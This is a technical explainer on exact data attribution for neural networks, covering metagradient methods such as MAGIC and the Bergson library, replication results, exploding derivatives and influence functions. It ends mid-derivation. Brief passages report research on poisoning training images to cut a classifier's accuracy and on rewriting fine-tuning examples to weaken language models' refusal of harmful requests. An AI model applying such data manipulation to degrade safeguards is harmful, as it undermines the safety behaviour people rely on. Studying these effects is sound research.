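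The number of training steps the program has to reverse matters as much as the size of the model. Engstrom and colleagues describe metagradients for models with up to two billion parameters, but in their data-selection experiments the data weights acted at only one late step. This was step 2,800 of 3,125 for CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, and 150 steps before the end for the language model Gemma-2B. A weight that acts at only one step cannot affect any earlier state, so the backward pass needs to cover only about 325 steps for CLIP and 150 for Gemma-2B. Attribution normally measures an example's effect throughout training, which requires a backward pass all the way to the first step.

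Ilyas and Engstrom differentiated through an entire fine-tuning run of Gemma-2B, but they used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original parameters and trains small matrices added to them. The optimizer state covers only these matrices, so each saved state is much smaller than the 24 gigabytes Adam would need for all two billion parameters.

### What exact replay requires

A repeated step must produce the same state as the original, so the program has to fix the order of the data, the random crops and flips used to vary training images, and every other random choice. It also has to control rounding. A GPU rounds the result of each addition, so the sum of many numbers depends slightly on the order in which it adds them, and some fast GPU routines do not keep that order constant. A difference in the last digit can grow over thousands of steps. If a replayed state drifts from the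 original, the program multiplies Jacobians from slightly different runs, and their product is not the exact derivative of either run.

Every operation in a training step must also have a usable second derivative, including the optimizer's update, which ordinary training never differentiates. Adam is a problem because it divides by a square root, whose slope becomes infinite at zero. For example, the parameters that represent a word not yet seen in training may have had only zero gradients, so their running average of squared gradients is zero. Engstrom and colleagues add a small constant inside the root. They used 10⁻¹⁷ for CLIP and 10⁻⁷ for Gemma-2B, and found that this choice, like the learning rate, affected whether the derivative was useful. The result is the exact derivative of training with the modified optimizer, which may differ slightly from the optimizer a developer would otherwise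 have used. Even an exact derivative can predict poorly if training lacks metasmoothness.

Memory can also run out within a single step. CLIP's loss compares every image in a batch with every caption, so a program cannot compute it by processing the examples in small groups and adding up their losses. With 4,096 image-caption pairs per batch, Engstrom and colleagues ran out of GPU memory when they tried to keep all the intermediate results. They again used recomputation, discarding the results inside the image and caption encoders and recomputing them in small groups when needed. This also let them divide the work among several GPUs.

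### Open-source implementations

Bergson, a free library from the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, contains the first public implementation of MAGIC, Ilyas and Engstrom's application of REPLAY to data weights. To check it against the original experiment, the developers fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and retrained it 400 times on subsets of the data. *Bergson* reports an LDS of 0.983 over 50 queries, comparable to the original result.

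Bergson offers REPLAY's recursive scheme and a simpler alternative that splits the run only once. For a run of T steps, the alternative saves about √T evenly spaced states on disk. When the backward pass reaches a segment, the program reruns that segment once and keeps its √T states in memory. A run of 10,000 steps therefore needs 100 states on disk, up to 100 in memory and roughly one additional training run. The strategy is essentially REPLAY with k = √T, although *Bergson* presents it as new.

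According to *MAGIC Attribution*, a page in the Bergson library's documentation, the recomputation in this scheme grows with T√T, not with T as in the paper. That would be true if the program returned to the last saved state separately for each step, which would take about 50 extra training runs for 10,000 steps. But the same page gives memory use as √T states, which is enough to hold a whole segment, so the paper's lower figure is more plausible.

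Much of the engineering in Bergson goes into making standard tools differentiable a second time:

- **The optimizer.** Bergson uses a library called torchopt, whose optimizers take the old state as input and return a new one. Automatic differentiation can follow such a function from start to finish.
- **Training on several GPUs.** Large models do not fit on one GPU, so a common method called fully sharded data parallelism (FSDP) divides the parameters among several and collects them when a layer needs them. PyTorch, the framework underneath, could not differentiate this exchange twice. Bergson patches PyTorch while the program is running to make it possible.
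- **Removing data.** To test a score, Bergson retrains with the example's weight set to zero and the batches otherwise unchanged.

The library can also give each token (a word or part of a word) its own data weight. One backward pass then produces a score for every token in the training set. Token-level scores are useful when only a few sentences of a long document affect the query.

The largest exact attribution in *Bergson* uses these token weights on a language model with seven billion parameters, whose developers had filtered dangerous biological knowledge out of its training data. *Bergson* fine-tunes the model on 130 million tokens, most of them from a collection related to hazardous knowledge, and looks for the tokens that improved its answers to a set of biosecurity questions. Averaging over the questions gives a single query, so one backward pass is enough. The run takes about 990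 steps, with 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens per batch.

Here, too, the developers trained only LoRA matrices. A full Adam state for seven billion parameters would take 84 gigabytes in 32-bit precision, and storing about 60 of them, as the √T scheme requires for a run of this length, would take more than 5 terabytes. To check the scores, they retrained the model without the 10% of tokens scored as most helpful. The loss on the biosecurity questions rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 after removing a random 10%. The scores clearly identified tokens that mattered, but the developers compared them only with random selection, so the experiment does not show how much worse a less computationally demanding attribution method would have done.

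Seven billion parameters is also the largest model size the developers had tested with their training program, according to Bergson's *Training*. For very large pretraining runs, they suggest using a faster library for the original run and Bergson only for the backward phase. Nobody appears to have tried this, and it may be difficult because if the two programs round differently, the states that Bergson recomputes between checkpoints will not exactly match those of the original run.

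The much larger model sizes often quoted for attribution libraries are for approximate methods. On one machine with eight GPUs, Bergson itself handles up to 72 billion parameters when it only compares gradients at a single checkpoint. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports attribution for models with 110 billion parameters on four GPUs, and an average speed 3.2 times that of the fastest competing library. The library's listed methods include gradient comparisons, influence functions and approximate ways of following an example's effect through training, but not exact unrolling.

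Exact unrolling also requires control over the training run. The developers of the Llama and Qwen language models publish the final parameters but not the intermediate checkpoints. *Bergson* points out that outsiders can therefore apply MAGIC only to fine-tuning they do themselves. The derivative then shows how the fine-tuning data changed the model, but it provides no scores for the far larger pretraining dataset.

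## How well the exact derivative predicts retraining

Testing the exact derivative means comparing its predictions with the outputs of retrained models. These outputs also vary with the random seed, so if retraining without an example and with a new seed changes the loss by 0.02, one run is not enough to tell which caused the change.

Ilyas and Engstrom split the expected error of a prediction into two parts. Let f(w) be the output of a training run with data weights w, which now also depends on the seed, and let f̂(w) be the prediction. Averaged over seeds, the squared error is

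E[(f̂(w) − f(w))²] = (f̂(w) − E[f(w)])² + E[(f(w) − E[f(w)])²].

The first term is the reducible error, the squared distance between the prediction and the average output. A better attribution method can bring it down to zero. The second term, the variance between runs, does not contain f̂, so no attribution method can reduce it.

Suppose, hypothetically, that removing different random subsets changes the average loss on a query with a standard deviation of about 0.01, while changing the seed changes the loss with a standard deviation of about 0.05. A method that predicted the average loss perfectly would have a correlation of only about 0.2 with the losses of single runs (0.01/√(0.01² + 0.05²)). Averaging the losses of 25 models per subset would reduce the noise to 0.01 and raise the correlation to about 0.7.

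Ilyas and Engstrom eliminate the second term by predicting how one particular model would have turned out with different data, a problem they call single-model attribution. Every retraining run keeps the starting parameters, batches and other random choices of the original run, and only the data weights change. The output is then a deterministic function of the data weights, so a perfect prediction is possible in principle. Some rounding noise can remain, but Deng and colleagues found it small compared with the other errors in their experiments. Hara and colleagues had already compared pairs of runs with matching random choices in 2019.

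### MAGIC's results

Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC in three settings:

| Model | Training data | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, a small image classifier, trained from scratch | 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, 12 epochs | Loss on 50 test photographs |
| GPT-2, fine-tuned | 4,608 chunks of Wikipedia text, 4 epochs | Loss on 50 other chunks |
| Gemma-2B, fine-tuned with LoRA | About 300,000 instructions with responses | Loss on 32 multiple-choice exam questions |

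In each setting, they removed random subsets containing 1% to 20% of the training data and retrained with the same seed and data order. They then calculated the LDS of MAGIC and two established approximations, TRAK and EK-FAC.

With 1% of the data removed, MAGIC reached an LDS of 0.96 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.25 for the better approximation. On Gemma-2B it reached 0.97, while the approximations did no better than guessing. MAGIC's predicted losses were also close to the actual losses without rescaling.

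The predictions became less accurate as more data was removed, which Ilyas and Engstrom attribute to curvature in the data weights. The effect of removing one example depends on which others remain, and a sum of individual scores omits these interactions. In CIFAR-10, 1% of the data is 500 photographs, which form about 125,000 pairs, and 20% is 10,000 photographs, which form about 50 million. Removing 20% instead of 1% therefore gives a sum with 20 times as many terms that omits about 400 times as many pairwise interactions.

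Ilyas and Engstrom call MAGIC "in some sense optimal among linear predictors", but this applies only to training sets close to the full dataset. When 20% of the data is removed, scores fitted to models retrained on the other 80% might predict better, because they could include some of the average effect of interactions between examples.

### One run or the average run

The comparison puts TRAK and EK-FAC at a disadvantage because both were designed to predict the average over many runs but are tested here on a single run. A run's response to removing training data is the average response over all seeds plus a deviation specific to that run. MAGIC differentiates through the run itself, so it can predict both. A method that estimates only the average response misses the deviation, however accurate its estimate is.

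The scores can depend heavily on the random seed. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch on web text and synthetic arithmetic, then used MAGIC to score 512-token blocks over short stretches of training. Rankings of the same blocks from runs with different seeds had correlations of only 0.00 to 0.08.

*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) proves that, over random subsets of equal size, two sets of summed scores have the same correlation as the scores themselves. When a run responds almost linearly, a method's LDS is therefore close to the correlation between its scores and the exact ones. Suppose the exact scores of two runs correlate at 0.08 because both contain the same average effect. A method that estimated the average effect of every example perfectly would then correlate with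 each run's exact scores at √0.08, giving an LDS of only about 0.28.

This is close to the 0.25 that the better approximation achieved on CIFAR-10, but the settings differ, and runs on CIFAR-10 may agree more closely. Fine-tuning runs probably agree more closely too, since they all start from the same pretrained model. Ilyas and Engstrom do not report how well the exact scores from different seeds agree, so it is unclear how much of MAGIC's lead comes from better estimates and how much from the choice of target. The target is unlikely to explain the whole lead, because earlier work also found only moderate correlations when testing approximations against average outputs.

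Ilyas and Engstrom reply that single-model attribution is the harder problem, and that solving it also solves the standard problem. The derivative of an average is the average of the derivatives, so averaging MAGIC's scores over several seeds gives the scores for the average run. But scores for the average run cannot be converted into scores for a particular model.

The argument is correct, but averaging over seeds multiplies the computation. At three to five training runs per seed, one query with ten seeds takes the computation of 30 to 50 training runs. On CIFAR-10 this would take 2.5 hours on one GPU instead of 15 minutes. Ilyas and Engstrom found TRAK and EK-FAC 20 to 100 times slower than MAGIC for one query, but the computing time of TRAK and EK-FAC hardly grows with the number of queries. MAGIC therefore loses its speed advantage at 20 to 100 queries with one seed, and at 2 to 10 queries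 with ten seeds.

The number of seeds needed depends on how well the runs agree. If the scores of any two runs have a correlation of ρ, the average over K runs correlates with the true average at

√(Kρ / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)).

Five seeds are enough for a correlation of 0.9 when ρ = 0.5, but they give 0.55 when ρ = 0.08. Reaching 0.9 then takes 49 seeds, which requires as much computation as about 150 to 250 training runs for a single query. Ilyas and Engstrom did not test averaging.

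Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026), in *Small edits, large models*, repeated MAGIC with five data orders. They fine-tuned a language model with one billion parameters on 118 passages that animal-welfare volunteers had added to Wikipedia and 118 unrelated Wikipedia passages. In all five runs, the ten most helpful passages for questions about animal welfare came from the volunteers, but which passages made the top ten varied. One passage that the paper highlights for its consistency made the top ten in four of the five runs, and several others did in three.

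For each run, Brazilek and colleagues checked the scores by removing each of five subsets in turn and retraining, and the predicted order of the subsets was always correct. They report a p-value below 10⁻²³ for each check, which cannot be right, because five subsets can be ordered in only 120 ways, so a random guess has a 1 in 120 chance of being correct. But all ten checks, five on animal-welfare questions and five on general ones, gave perfect results, which is very unlikely to be luck.

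The right target depends on how the scores will be used. An engineer investigating why a deployed model gave a certain answer needs scores for the run that produced it. Someone choosing data for the next model needs effects that will recur with another seed, and perhaps with other training settings. Lee and colleagues found that block rankings did not carry over to a different batch size or optimizer either, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.09. The types of text with the most extreme scores stayed the same across runs, however, so conclusions about whole categories of data are safer than conclusions about single examples.

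Even for a single model, the counterfactual is somewhat artificial, because MAGIC's tests leave the removed examples' places in the batches empty. A developer who deletes data and retrains would normally fill those places and reshuffle the data, which amounts to a new run.

### Replications

The clearest independent confirmation comes from *Bergson*, which replicated the GPT-2 experiment and obtained an LDS of 0.983. On the same retrained models, SOURCE, which approximates unrolling in a few segments, scored 0.387, EK-FAC scored 0.257, and TrackStar, which uses compressed gradients, scored 0.184. The replication used a batch size of 64 because the original paper did not state one, and it used its own value for the small constant inside Adam's square root. This suggests that the result does not depend on one exact configuration.

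Chen and colleagues, including Ilyas, tested MAGIC again with 500 queries and 300 retrained models. On CIFAR-10, the LDS averaged over ten seeds was 0.909 with 1% removed and 0.778 with 5% removed. The 1% result is below the original 0.96, although both tests used a ResNet-9. This may be because the new runs had 2,000 steps, compared with 600 in the original. Using an approximate method, Deng and colleagues found that the first-order error grows with the learning rate and the number of steps left in the run. However, Chen and colleagues also changed other training settings, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of run length.

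For a language model fine-tuned on short stories, Chen and colleagues measured an LDS of 0.995 with 1% of the data removed and 0.996 with 5% removed. The model had 92 million parameters and had been pretrained for 14,000 steps. Fine-tuning lasted only 256 steps, with a peak learning rate less than a hundredth of that used in pretraining. The parameters probably moved very little, which may explain why a linear prediction worked almost perfectly.

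Two of the three original settings were also fine-tuning runs. Lee and colleagues instead tested a model with 152 million parameters while it was still learning arithmetic, continuing training for 100 steps from each of four checkpoints. Within these windows, the median LDS for removing 1% of the blocks was between 0.86 and 0.99. A method that only compares gradients at the starting checkpoint scored 0.21 and 0.13 on two of the windows. However, scores computed over the full training run of a smaller model failed to predict retraining.

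The CIFAR-10 classifiers are therefore the only models in these experiments for which MAGIC predicted well over a whole run from random starting parameters. *Limitations*, in the Bergson library's documentation, also warns that MAGIC relies on a training setup that responds smoothly to changes in the data weights.

### Removing chosen examples

A high LDS for random removals does not guarantee accurate predictions when the examples with the most extreme scores are removed. Removing those examples changes the output much more than removing a random subset, in which helpful and harmful effects partly cancel. They are also likely to resemble one another, so the interactions that a linear prediction ignores may be stronger.

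In its seven-billion-parameter experiment, *Bergson* removed top-ranked tokens and compared the resulting rise in loss with the rise from removing random tokens. It did not test whether the scores predicted the size of the rise.

Lee and colleagues removed whole categories of data. Their arithmetic text came in four forms: worked examples, isolated facts such as "88 * 2 = 176", verbal instructions and code. Starting from the point at which the model solved its first test problems, they continued training without one of the four forms, or without an equal amount of random data. They measured how many of 200 test problems the model then solved, averaged over three seeds:

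| Removed | Problems solved | Share of the most helpful 5% of blocks, relative to share of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples | 0 | 2.64 |
| Isolated facts | 126 | 2.14 |
| Code | 139 | 1.39 |
| Verbal instructions | 143.7 | 1.21 |
| Random data | 148 | – |

The two measures put the four forms in the same order, although four items would match by chance one time in 24. But MAGIC's prediction for removing a category is minus the sum of its scores, not its share of top-ranked blocks. Worked examples were almost as common among the most harmful blocks as among the most helpful ones, and the average score of each category was small and changed sign between windows. The sums therefore did not reliably predict that the model would fail to learn the task without the worked examples.

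This was a much harder test than the ones MAGIC had passed. Each category made up 12.5% of the data instead of 1%, and training lasted eight epochs instead of two. The worked examples were also the only text in the format of the test problems, so the model may have failed partly because it never learned to write answers in that format.

### Adding and rewriting examples

The same derivative can predict the effect of adding data. A candidate example enters the original run with a weight of 0, so it has no effect on training. The slope with respect to that weight predicts the effect of raising it to 1, which adds the example. Rewriting an example removes the old version and adds the new one, so the predicted effect is the new version's score minus the old version's. Ilyas and Engstrom present their method as covering both additions and removals, but they tested only removals.

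Evidence on rewriting training examples comes from an approximate method, EK-FAC. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) used it to find the fine-tuning examples that most increased or decreased four language models' tendency to decline unanswerable questions. They selected the top and bottom 2.5% of the ranked data. In separate runs with the same data order, they deleted these examples, doubled their weight, or replaced the responses and kept the instructions.

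Deleting the examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Replacing their responses with refusals made the models refuse more often, and replacing them with direct answers made the models refuse less often. Rewriting the same number of random examples had much smaller effects.

A second experiment, on refusing harmful requests, followed a similar pattern. On one benchmark, where higher scores mean safer, the unmodified model scored 0.841. Deleting the examples ranked as most helpful for refusal lowered the score only to 0.825, while deleting random examples lowered it to 0.806. Rewriting the helpful examples to discourage refusal lowered it to 0.416, compared with 0.631 for rewriting random examples. On another benchmark, choosing examples by rank rather than at random made little difference to the rewriting results, with scores of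 0.334 and 0.346.

One plausible explanation is that deleting a response removes only what it taught, which many of the remaining examples may also teach, whereas rewriting it pushes the model in a new direction. Luo and colleagues also recomputed the EK-FAC scores after replacing responses with refusals, and the scores shifted strongly toward encouraging refusal, so the first-order formula correctly predicted the direction of the change, at least for these rewrites.

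Deletion may have had weak effects because EK-FAC ranked the examples poorly, so the result is not direct evidence against the exact derivative. The outcome measure may also have hidden some effects. Luo and colleagues ranked examples by their influence on the probability of certain responses, but counted how often the models declined to answer. A small change in probability often leaves the answer unchanged, so even a perfectly predicted effect might not show up in that count.

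## When the derivative explodes or misleads

MAGIC's predictions need a derivative that is finite and stays accurate for changes as large as removing 1% of the data, and standard training guarantees neither property. When Engstrom and colleagues differentiated through ordinary training setups, the derivatives were often infinite and generally did not help them improve those setups.

### Why derivatives explode

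An early example's effect on the final model passes through the Jacobian of every later training step. With learning rate η, each step multiplies the effect by 1 − ηh in a direction with curvature h. The effect grows if the curvature is negative, or so high that the step overshoots the minimum and lands further away than it started. Growth of just 1% per step multiplies the effect by about 21,000 over 1,000 steps.

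The directions that stretch vary from step to step, and one step can undo the stretching of another, so the outcome depends on the whole product of Jacobians. Mathematicians measure its average growth with the largest Lyapunov exponent:

λ = (1/T) · ln ‖J_T ⋯ J₂J₁‖, for large T,

where ‖·‖ is the largest factor by which the product lengthens any vector. If λ is positive, two runs that start almost identically separate exponentially. If they also stay within a bounded region, the process is chaotic. Much of the theory comes from recurrent neural networks, which apply the same layer again and again to a sequence. *Lyapunov spectra of chaotic recurrent neural networks* (2020) links these exponents to the speed at which gradients explode or vanish, and *On the difficulty of learning chaotic dynamics with RNNs* (2021) proves that gradients diverge when such a network's internal state becomes chaotic.

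Gradient descent can be chaotic even with one parameter. The loss (4/3)θ³ − (3/2)θ² has a minimum at θ = 0.75. With a learning rate of 1, which is far too high, the update is

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − (4θₜ² − 3θₜ) = 4θₜ(1 − θₜ),

a textbook example of chaos. If θ starts between 0 and 1, it stays there, but small differences double at each step on average. Starting from 0.3, ten steps lead to 0.043. The exact derivative of this result with respect to the starting point is −455, so starting from 0.301 should lower it by 0.455, to an impossible −0.412. The actual result is 0.620. The derivative is correct, but it describes only changes much smaller than 0.001. After 100 steps, it would typically be around 10³⁰ and useful only for unimaginably small changes.

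Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Gradients are Not All You Need*, found the same problem in robot simulations, physics and machine learning. They cite earlier reports of chaos in optimization by Pearlmutter (1996) and Maclaurin and colleagues (2015). In one experiment, a small neural network calculated the updates for another network that was learning to read digits. Metz and colleagues varied the first network's parameters along a line and plotted the resulting loss. The curve was smooth after a few updates, but parts of it became jagged after more updates, even though the runs contained no randomness. They chose this example from ten candidates to highlight the instability, and many other directions gave flat, smooth curves.

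In another experiment, Metz and colleagues used an optimizer to pack discs of two sizes into a box, then differentiated the final energy with respect to the diameter of the smaller discs. Earlier researchers had done this successfully with discs that started near a stable packing. When the discs started at random positions, small changes led to quite different packings, and the gradients varied more as the number of steps grew. Fine-tuning a pretrained model may be like starting near a stable packing, and training from scratch like starting at random positions, although the analogy is loose.

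Two common remedies make the gradient finite by changing it. Truncation drops the longest products of Jacobians, and clipping limits the gradient's size. When Metz and colleagues taught a simulated robot to walk by differentiating through 400 steps of simulation, only a narrow range of truncation lengths worked, and no clipping setting did. In such cases, they suggest estimating the gradient by perturbing the inputs and rerunning the process, instead of computing it exactly. For data attribution, this amounts to retraining on many random datasets, which differentiation was meant to avoid.

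### Measuring metasmoothness

A derivative is useful for prediction if it changes little when the training setup changes slightly. Optimization theory calls a function f β-smooth at a point z if

‖∇f(z) − ∇f(z′)‖ ≤ β · ‖z − z′‖ for all z′.

Nobody can check every z′ for a training run. A failed check could also mean either that the function changes abruptly or that the program computed its gradient badly. Engstrom and colleagues therefore propose a test that needs no metagradients, only three training runs with the same random choices. Let z be the part of the setup that varies (such as data weights or pixels), v a random direction and h a small number.

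1. Train with z, z + hv and z + 2hv.
2. For each model parameter, calculate the change from the first run to the second and from the second to the third.
3. Give the parameter +1 if the two changes have the same sign and −1 if they have opposite signs.
4. Average these values over all parameters, weighting each by the size of its total change from the first run to the third.

The result, called empirical metasmoothness, lies between −1 and 1. Here is an invented model with three parameters:

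| Parameter | Value at 0 | Value at h | Value at 2h | Signs agree? | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.15 | Yes | 0.05 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.27 | Yes | 0.03 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.52 | No | 0.02 |

The score is (0.05 + 0.03 − 0.02)/0.10 = 0.6.

If training were so chaotic that the three runs ended at unrelated values, the score would average 0. The two changes between successive runs would have the same sign only when the second value fell between the other two, which happens a third of the time. The total change from the first value to the third would then be twice as large on average as in the other cases, which would offset their being twice as common.

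The test compares only signs, so a parameter that moves ten times as far in the second interval as in the first still counts as smooth. It also checks only one direction from one starting point, and it measures changes in the parameters, not in the query. Engstrom and colleagues accept these limits because in practice the score predicted how useful the metagradients were.

### Smoother training recipes

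To find out which design choices matter, Engstrom and colleagues trained ResNet-9 image classifiers on CIFAR-10 in many configurations. Their z was a change to the pixels of 1,000 random training images. Three choices consistently increased metasmoothness:

- **Wider layers.** They tried networks at 1, 1.5 and 2 times the standard width.
- **Normalization before the nonlinearity.** Batch normalization rescales the signals inside a network to a standard mean and spread. It can come before or after the nonlinear function that each layer applies, and training was smoother when it came before.
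- **Smaller outputs.** They multiplied the network's final outputs by 1, 0.5 or 0.125.

Batch size also mattered, but a smooth training recipe doesn't necessarily need large batches. In a later experiment, Engstrom and colleagues used batches of 250, the smallest size they had tried, with the widest network and the smallest output scale.

Standard setups were not metasmooth, while the best configurations had a metasmoothness of around 0.5. All the configurations classified roughly 90% to 92% of test images correctly, and the smoothest came close to the most accurate. Engstrom and colleagues also used metagradients to change the training images to raise the validation loss, and this worked better in smoother setups. They did not test data weights, so the study supports the recipe for attribution only indirectly.

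As with the change to Adam, the scores then apply to a somewhat different model, but some of the information carries over. In a data-poisoning experiment, Engstrom and colleagues used metagradients to alter 1,000 of 40,000 training images to make a smooth classifier less accurate, and its accuracy fell from 92.0% to 78.1%. The same altered images lowered a standard classifier's accuracy from 92.8% to 82.6%. A strong effect found with one training recipe can therefore carry over to another, but the experiment does not show that individual influence scores would.

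Ilyas and Engstrom offer a simpler workaround. They train for a few hundred steps, treat the result as if it were a pretrained model, and start attribution there. They report that this is enough to make training smooth, but the workaround gives no scores for the data used in those first steps.

### A full run that overflowed

Lee and colleagues tested the limits of exact attribution in ordinary language-model training. Their training text included arithmetic problems that multiply and then add, while the test problems reversed the order, such as taking 7, adding 45 and then multiplying by 3. They trained a model with 86 million parameters from scratch for 30,518 steps, and it solved 189 of 200 test problems. They then used Bergson's implementation of MAGIC to differentiate through the whole training run.

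The metagradient grew by 0.4% to 0.5% with every step of the backward pass. At 0.45% per step, it would grow by a factor of about 10⁵⁹ over 30,518 steps, but the largest number the 32-bit format can represent is about 3.4 × 10³⁸. As a result, 44.7% of the scores were not finite. These were presumably the scores of the blocks used in roughly the first 13,600 steps, because the backward pass reaches the earliest data last.

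Lee and colleagues next limited the size of the metagradient during the backward pass, which made every score finite without changing the trained model. To check the scores, they retrained without each of 12 random subsets of the data, then repeated the test with a second seed. The LDS was 0.217 for one seed and 0.168 for the other, and neither differed significantly from zero. But with only 12 subsets, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.217 runs from about −0.4 to 0.7. The test therefore rules out near-perfect accuracy here, which MAGIC reached elsewhere, but not a moderate correlation.

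Clipping may have caused part of the failure. Shrinking the metagradient at one step also shrinks the scores of all the data used before that step, so repeated clipping gives early examples too little weight relative to late ones. A program could avoid both the overflow and this distortion by storing the metagradient's scale as a separate number, but the predictions would still be absurdly large. The largest finite score in the unclipped run predicts that removing one block of text would change the loss by 5.5 × 10³⁰, whereas a model that guessed uniformly among 50,000 tokens would have a loss of about 11.

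Changing the optimizer did not solve the problem. Without a constant inside Adam's square root, even a short stretch of training produced scores that were not finite, probably because the square root has infinite slope at zero, not because of compounding. A constant of 10⁻⁶ fixed this for short stretches. Larger constants of 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻² might have made the full run more stable, but models trained with them solved none of the test problems. Clipping the ordinary gradients during training, or replacing Adam with the Muon optimizer, produced models that learned the task about equally well. It is still unknown whether another optimizer could make the full-run scores reliable.

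### Short windows

Lee and colleagues obtained much better results by attributing only a short window of training that began at a saved checkpoint. They tested many windows on the 86-million-parameter models, each time removing random sets containing 1% of the blocks and retraining from the same checkpoint:

| Steps in the window | Blocks per batch | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 512 | 0.90 to 0.99 |
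| 100 | 128 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 256 | 0.57 to 0.94 |
| 200 | 64 | 0.08 |
| 200 | 256 | 0.28 |
| 400 | 256 | −0.08 |

With batches of 256, longer windows clearly did worse. The effect of batch size is harder to judge because windows with smaller batches usually had more steps. Lee and colleagues did not run 100 steps with batches of 512 at this model size, which would have helped to separate the effects of batch size and step count. Most configurations also used only one seed.

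Overflow can't explain the failure at 400 steps, because at 0.45% per step the metagradient would grow only about sixfold. More likely, removing 1% of the data changed the parameters enough to change the later Jacobians, so the derivative no longer predicted the effect of the removal well. Deng and colleagues found errors of this kind in approximate methods too. A finite score of a plausible size can therefore still be wrong, and retraining is the only way to detect the error.

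The four 100-step windows of the larger, 152-million-parameter model used batches of 512. The median LDS was 0.99 in three windows and 0.86 in the fourth, which began when the model had just solved its first test problems. Each test used 48 subsets, so these results are much more precise than those for the full run.

The windows show less about the finished model than one might infer from the scores. They started between steps 1,510 and 4,530 of a 91,553-step run, so they covered only an early phase. At each checkpoint, Lee and colleagues branched off from the original run and trained on new text with larger batches and a constant learning rate. The scores explain how the loss changed on these branches, but the number of test problems the model could solve hardly changed.

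An attribution window that starts late in training can also miss the data responsible for a model's performance. In another experiment, Lee and colleagues pretrained one model on web text and another on code, then trained both on the same arithmetic data for 800 steps. The model pretrained on web text solved 26 of the 200 test problems, and the one pretrained on code solved 130. Exact attribution was very accurate within the arithmetic phase, with an LDS above 0.99 in a 25-step window for each model. But such a window yields scores only for arithmetic text, so it cannot identify the pretraining data responsible for the gap.

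Despite these limits, *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) also avoids differentiating through the entire run. It divides the run into a small number of segments and differentiates through those to learn how much weight to give each training example.

### Individual blocks and types of text

The block rankings from Lee and colleagues' windows hardly carried over to other seeds or training settings, and even the top 5% of blocks overlapped only about as much as expected by chance. Poor estimates probably don't explain this, because scores from most of these windows were good predictors of retraining results in their own run. A block's effect seems to depend on details such as when it appears and which other blocks share its batch.

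Patterns across types of text did carry over. For the larger model, the table gives each type's share of the most helpful 5% of blocks and of the most harmful 5%, both relative to its share of all the blocks, so a value of 1 is what one would expect by chance:

| Type of text | 0 problems solved at start | 17 solved | 89 solved | 174 solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples | 2.83 / 2.63 | 2.64 / 2.43 | 2.10 / 1.92 | 1.44 / 1.21 |
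| Isolated facts | 2.13 / 2.15 | 2.14 / 2.16 | 2.40 / 2.48 | 1.63 / 1.61 |
| Code | 1.20 / 1.21 | 1.39 / 1.41 | 1.51 / 1.48 | 0.98 / 1.02 |
| Verbal instructions | 0.96 / 1.07 | 1.21 / 1.23 | 1.15 / 1.16 | 0.89 / 0.82 |
| Web text | 0.22 / 0.23 | 0.16 / 0.19 | 0.21 / 0.24 | 0.77 / 0.83 |

Worked examples and isolated facts were over-represented at both extremes, and web text was rare at both until the model had mostly learned the task. The pattern was similar for the smaller model.

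The scores show that arithmetic text strongly affects the arithmetic loss in both directions, perhaps simply because its gradients have more in common with those of the test problems. The helpful blocks alone would suggest that worked examples help, but the harmful blocks are equally good evidence that they hurt.

The one exception to this pattern was in windows that began from fully trained small models, where web text became more prominent and worked examples less so. Lee and colleagues attribute the change to the web text being new to those models, which had already seen all the arithmetic blocks in the windows.

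### Why MAGIC succeeded elsewhere

Three differences might explain why MAGIC predicted retraining almost perfectly in earlier tests but failed on this full run.

This run had over 15 times as many steps as the longest run for which Chen and colleagues confirmed good predictions, which had 2,000. At 0.45% per step, the metagradient would grow about 8,000-fold over 2,000 steps, compared with 10⁵⁹-fold over the full run. But length cannot be the whole explanation, because a language model failed after 400 steps while image classifiers succeeded after 600 and 2,000.

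A pretrained start may have helped GPT-2 and Gemma-2B, whose parameters probably moved little during fine-tuning. It was not necessary for the image classifiers, which started from random parameters. Prior training was not enough for the 400-step window, which began after 2,755 steps, far more than the few hundred that Ilyas and Engstrom recommend. However, the model was just beginning to solve the test problems then and may have been changing unusually fast.

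The training recipe could explain why the image classifiers succeeded. Ilyas and Engstrom used a network 2.5 times the standard width, multiplied its outputs by 0.04, trained with batches of 1,000 and replaced max pooling with a smooth approximation, whereas Lee and colleagues trained fairly ordinary language models. The constant in Adam's square root is unlikely to be the decisive difference, since their short windows used 10⁻⁶, the same value that worked for Gemma-2B, and GPT-2 needed only 10⁻⁸.

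No experiment has tested these explanations separately. One could train the same language model with a standard and a smoothed recipe, from random and pretrained parameters, and compare the predictions over runs of increasing length. Measuring metasmoothness in each case would take only three training runs, but Lee and colleagues do not report it. Their evidence that full-run attribution fails comes from a single preprint that used one small model design and two seeds, so it is too early to say that exact attribution cannot work for a language model trained from scratch.

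## Influence functions, which differentiate the optimum instead of the run

Exact unrolling can fail because each example's effect has to pass through every later step of training. Influence functions skip these steps by treating training as a search for the parameters with the lowest loss, and calculating how those parameters change when the weight on a training example changes. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) traces the technique to robust statistics, and to work by Hampel (1974) and Cook (1979). Koh and Liang brought it to deep learning.

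### Deriving the formula

Let θ*(w) be the parameters that minimize the weighted average loss. At a minimum the gradient is zero:

(1/N) Σ wᵢ ∇ℓ(zᵢ, θ*(w)) = 0.

This holds for every w, so the derivative of the left side with respect to wⱼ must also be zero. Raising wⱼ has two effects on the left side. It adds more of example j's gradient, and it moves the minimum, which changes all the gradients through the Hessian H of the average loss:

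(1/N) ∇ℓ(zⱼ, θ*) + H · dθ*/dwⱼ = 0.

Solving for dθ*/dwⱼ and taking the inner product with the query's gradient gives the influence function:

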